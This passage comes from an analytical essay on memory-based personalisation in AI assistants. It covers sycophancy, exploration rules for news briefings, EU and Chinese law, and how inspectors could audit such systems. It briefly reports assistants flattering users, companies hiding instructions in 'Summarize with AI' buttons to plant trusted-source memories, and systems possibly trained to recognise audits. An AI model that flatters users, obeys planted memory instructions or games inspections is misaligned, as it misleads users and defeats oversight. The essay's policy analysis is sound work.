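Some people would reject the word "enough" in the fourth premise. If users want an assistant that reflects them, the right amount of unrequested exploration may be none. Altman came close to this view in the August interview, saying that ChatGPT should start from a "middle stance" and that "you should be able to push it pretty far". Altman said it should be "super woke" if a user wants that, and Columbia Journalism Review quotes Altman as saying "it should reflect you" about a user who wants it to be conservative. After users complained about the launch of GPT-5, Altman wrote that the world needed "more per-user customization of model personality", a statement Futurism covered critically.

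OpenAI's published position is more qualified. *Intellectual freedom by design* describes objectivity as the default and states that ChatGPT "shouldn't simply echo your view or validate everything you say". It also says people should be able to customise the product. *The power of personalized AI* gives the examples of a scientist who wants a lab assistant and a carer who wants a supportive tone, and argues that customisation works best with transparency about why ChatGPT responds as it does.

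Critics think memory can lead an assistant to agree with its user without being asked to. Batista and Griffiths, who compared impartial and confirming examples in an experiment, describe a loop in which users end up "insulated from the truth by the very tools they use to seek it". Staiman and Zhou want an AI research partner to learn a person's working habits but leave the conclusions to that person.

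The two sides are partly talking about different users. Altman imagines one who states a preference. If Ana types "give me a conservative briefing", her request resembles a subscription to a conservative newspaper, and a law that made the assistant add left-wing articles would interfere with her choice of reading. But if the assistant infers her politics from the stories she lingers on and adjusts the briefing without telling her, she hasn't made that choice. In the logs that Dash and colleagues studied, users had asked for only about 4% of the notes. Altman's remark about sliders makes this second case more important, since an assistant can adapt to people who won't state their preferences only by inferring them.

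A newspaper subscriber also usually knows the paper's slant, while a chatbot user may not know the chatbot's. Columbia Journalism Review describes interviews by Nick Hagar of Northwestern University in which all twenty participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought it was less biased. Someone who believes a briefing is neutral has no reason to correct for its slant. Altman's argument is therefore strong when a user has knowingly asked the assistant to reflect them, but weak when the assistant has guessed.

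### Perhaps the fault is sycophancy

A sceptic could accept that assistants with memory often serve people badly and still think exploration is the wrong cure. Much of the harm that researchers have measured is sycophancy. Bensal and colleagues removed about two-thirds of it on moral questions by keeping notes on both sides of a conversation, without any exploration. OpenAI also treated its 2025 failure as sycophancy. Altman called the updates "too sycophant-y and annoying" in a post quoted by Fortune. A more accurate assistant would help Ana every day without giving her odd briefings.

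This diagnosis seems right about advice, provided that accuracy also covers which true facts the assistant selects. An occasional fair answer to a request for advice does little for Ana.

The problem with her briefing is that the assistant, stuck on headlines, is wrong about what she likes. Honesty can't replace the evidence it never collected. The assistant has told her nothing false or flattering, and no fact settles whether economics or science should come first.

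Researchers could test how much of the narrowing is due to sycophancy by giving a memory system to a model that shows little sycophancy in tests, then repeating the test by Tan and colleagues. If its answers lose as much variety as those of other models, sycophancy isn't the main cause.

Removing sycophancy should probably come before requiring exploration, because an assistant that explores while it still learns from approval may find the kind of flattery Ana likes best.

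### Six rules for one assistant

A government or developer that accepted the argument would still have to decide what to require. The table compares six options, including no rule, for Ana's briefing and advice.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs Ana | Sense of autonomy it may offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | More than a 15% risk of a permanently worse briefing | An adequate range of options, if she has few other sources |
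| Fixed 5% floor | A permanent mistake about briefing styles | Two to four good mornings a year | Her present wishes, and consent if nobody tells her |
| 5% floor she can switch off | The same mistake, while the floor is on | The same, while it is on | Little, if she knows about it |
| Regular question about her profile | Outdated notes that she would recognise as wrong | A few minutes a year | Little, unless it becomes nagging |
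| Profile-free second answer on request | Some lost alternatives | Time to read it, when she asks | None |
| Fading and editable memory | Old notes that keep shaping new answers | Having to repeat herself | Her earlier wishes, if they fade too |

The fixed floor is the only rule that works no matter what Ana does, but that is also its flaw. Even after she has compared both styles and asked for headlines, the assistant must sometimes send her the other style.

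An off switch answers that objection, and if few people change their settings, most users would keep the floor. Those who switch it off may be the ones who most dislike hearing anything new, so the rule would do least for some of the people its supporters worry about. But they would at least have made the choice themselves, which they can't do if the assistant never explores.

Asking can be much quicker than a floor. If the assistant checks Ana's profile with her every three months, it will learn of a change about six weeks after it happens, on average. A 5% floor took 400 mornings in the earlier example. In the study of uncertain preferences, people also liked replies that asked or checked. But Ana can report only changes she has noticed, so she would confirm a profile that is wrong about the longer briefing.

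The second answer, written without Ana's profile, shows her what the profile changes. Staiman and Zhou recommend that researchers make a similar comparison by asking the same question in their usual account and in a temporary chat without memory. Differences in tone and organisation are little cause for concern, but different sources or conclusions mean the profile is affecting more than style. The second answer isn't neutral, because a model has its own tendencies even without a profile. Ana will also see it only if she thinks to ask.

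Fading memory would help keep the assistant from treating Ana as she was at 25. If a note loses half its weight every six months, it has a sixteenth of its original weight after two years. A note about a nut allergy should not fade this way. Ana's January request for contrary articles would also have lost over 40% of its weight by June, though she had not withdrawn it. Staiman and Zhou suggest that systems separate preferences about presentation from beliefs and earlier conclusions. A developer could use that division to decide what fades, keeping "prefers short items" and letting "thinks her sister is jealous" expire.

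OpenAI already offers some editing by letting people correct ChatGPT's summary of them and say which topics it should raise and when. Editing could also help against notes that other people have planted. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in February Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies trying to make assistants remember them as trusted sources by hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. But deletion has to work, and in July 2025 Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found that systems sometimes deleted memories on request and at other times restored deleted ones.

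The question, the second answer and the editable memory have few drawbacks and could easily be used together. But all three rely on Ana's attention, because she has to answer, ask or edit, and people who have stopped noticing what they miss are the least likely to do so. A floor doesn't need her attention, but that also makes it the easiest to impose without her agreement.

### What existing law requires

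European law already contains something like the profile-free answer. The *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates online services that carry or organise other people's information. Article 38 (reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*) requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each of their recommender systems. Freshfields explain that, in broad terms, people must be able to use the service without the recommender drawing on personal data for insights about them. A briefing fitted to a profile of Ana's interests looks like a clear case of profiling.

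The duty applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union and that the European Commission has formally designated. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. If Ana uses a smaller assistant, Article 38 does not apply to it.

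How far the duty extends is uncertain even for ChatGPT. The Act defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform", but the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. Read literally, the definition would exclude search engines' recommender systems, and Article 38's mention of search engines would be pointless. A regulator will therefore probably read the definition more broadly.

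Lorente and Gardhouse argued for treating ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform, partly because users can publish their own customised versions of it. Using both labels would have avoided the problem. But *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out that the platform label also protects a service from liability for content that users supply, which fits badly when the model writes the answers.

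The designation may also leave out ordinary conversation. In Stan's example, asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. By the same reasoning, the Act should cover Ana's briefing when it relies on a web search, but perhaps not the advice about her sister. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function might count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks along with those of search.

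Those risk assessments could matter more than Article 38. Very large services must assess systemic risks, including those to media pluralism, freedom of information and mental well-being, and take reasonable measures against the risks they find. The Act lists testing and adapting algorithms as one possible measure. A company could offer exploration as such a measure, and the Commission could treat the narrowing of many users' news as a systemic risk. But the Act does not mention exploration or set a minimum for it.

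The European Union's AI Act reaches further, because its ban on manipulation applies to AI systems of any size, including personal assistants. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes Article 5(1)(a) as covering "subliminal techniques" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour. The Commission's guidelines treat subliminal techniques as covert ones that can bypass a person's rational defences, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For the ban to apply, the distortion must also impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that gradually drops science from a briefing would hardly meet these conditions, but one that deceived Ana into giving up medical treatment might.

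China has two relevant sets of rules. One, a regulation on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, requires providers to let people turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics and choose or delete the tags used to make them. It also encourages, but doesn't require, providers to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar items. That is closer to exploration than anything in the two European laws. The regulation could apply to a personal assistant because it covers algorithms that generate content as well as those that rank it.

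The newer Chinese rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists "excessively catering to users", inducing dependency and damaging people's real relationships among the forbidden practices. Critics fear something close to this in Ana's quarrel with her sister. But the rules expressly exclude services such as question answering and work assistants if they don't offer this kind of interaction, so they would not cover her briefing. They might cover the advice if the assistant also acted as her companion. The maximum fine under these rules is about $30,000, while Stan puts the maximum under the Digital Services Act at 6% of a company's global annual revenue.

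So some of these laws apply to personal assistants, at least in part, but none requires an assistant to explore. Articles that give Ana an option without profiling don't guarantee that she gets variety either, because a briefing made without profiling could lead with economics every day for everyone.

### How anyone could check

To check a fixed floor, an inspector would have to count the exploratory answers, which requires knowing which answer the assistant rated best each time. A bandit algorithm stores its estimates, so an inspector could use its log to find when it chose against them. A language model usually keeps no such list, and its developer could relabel ordinary answers as exploratory afterwards. A better rule would require the system to mark an answer as exploratory before writing it and to record what it would otherwise have given. Inspectors could then compare a sample of the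 pairs to see whether the answers differed in subject or only in length. They should also check who picked any new subject, because a space reserved for unfamiliar material would be attractive to advertisers.

Ana could not do this alone. With the usual statistical safeguards, it takes about 500 briefings to distinguish an assistant that explores on 5% of mornings from one that explores on 2.5%, and she would need more than sixteen months to collect them. An inspector with 50 test accounts could collect 500 in ten days, provided that the exploratory briefings are marked.

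Inspectors could also use test accounts to check results directly. They could give each account a history of enjoying headlines, then change its reactions and measure how long the assistant takes to detect the change. A rule based on that delay would let developers choose between experimenting, asking the user and giving old notes less weight over time. It would also be harder to satisfy with trivial variation than a rule that sets a percentage. But developers might train their systems to recognise the test, and simulated reactions are more consistent than Ana's.

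To study real users, outsiders need data from the company. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains that very large services under the Digital Services Act must undergo annual independent audits and may have to disclose data to regulators. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that approved researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks, while other researchers get only publicly accessible data. Ana's conversations are private, so research on narrowing would need either the access given to approved researchers or donated logs like those Dash and colleagues used.

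Checking that an option exists is easier than checking that people can use it. In April 2025 Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, complained about the accessibility of Meta's feed without profiling. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, made a similar complaint about YouTube, calling its option counter-intuitive and difficult to access. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* doubts whether the Commission's inquiries will go beyond transparency and safety to secure meaningful alternatives to profiling. A profile-free second answer could also be hard to find if its button were three menus deep. Inspectors could ask a few hundred ordinary users to find the button and count how many succeed within a minute.

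Users can do some checking themselves. In May 2026 OpenAI added a control called "memory sources", which shows some of the context ChatGPT used to personalise an answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). If it showed Ana that her briefing relied on a two-year-old note about central banks, she could delete the note. It could not show her the stories the note had kept out, so she would still need a second briefing for comparison.
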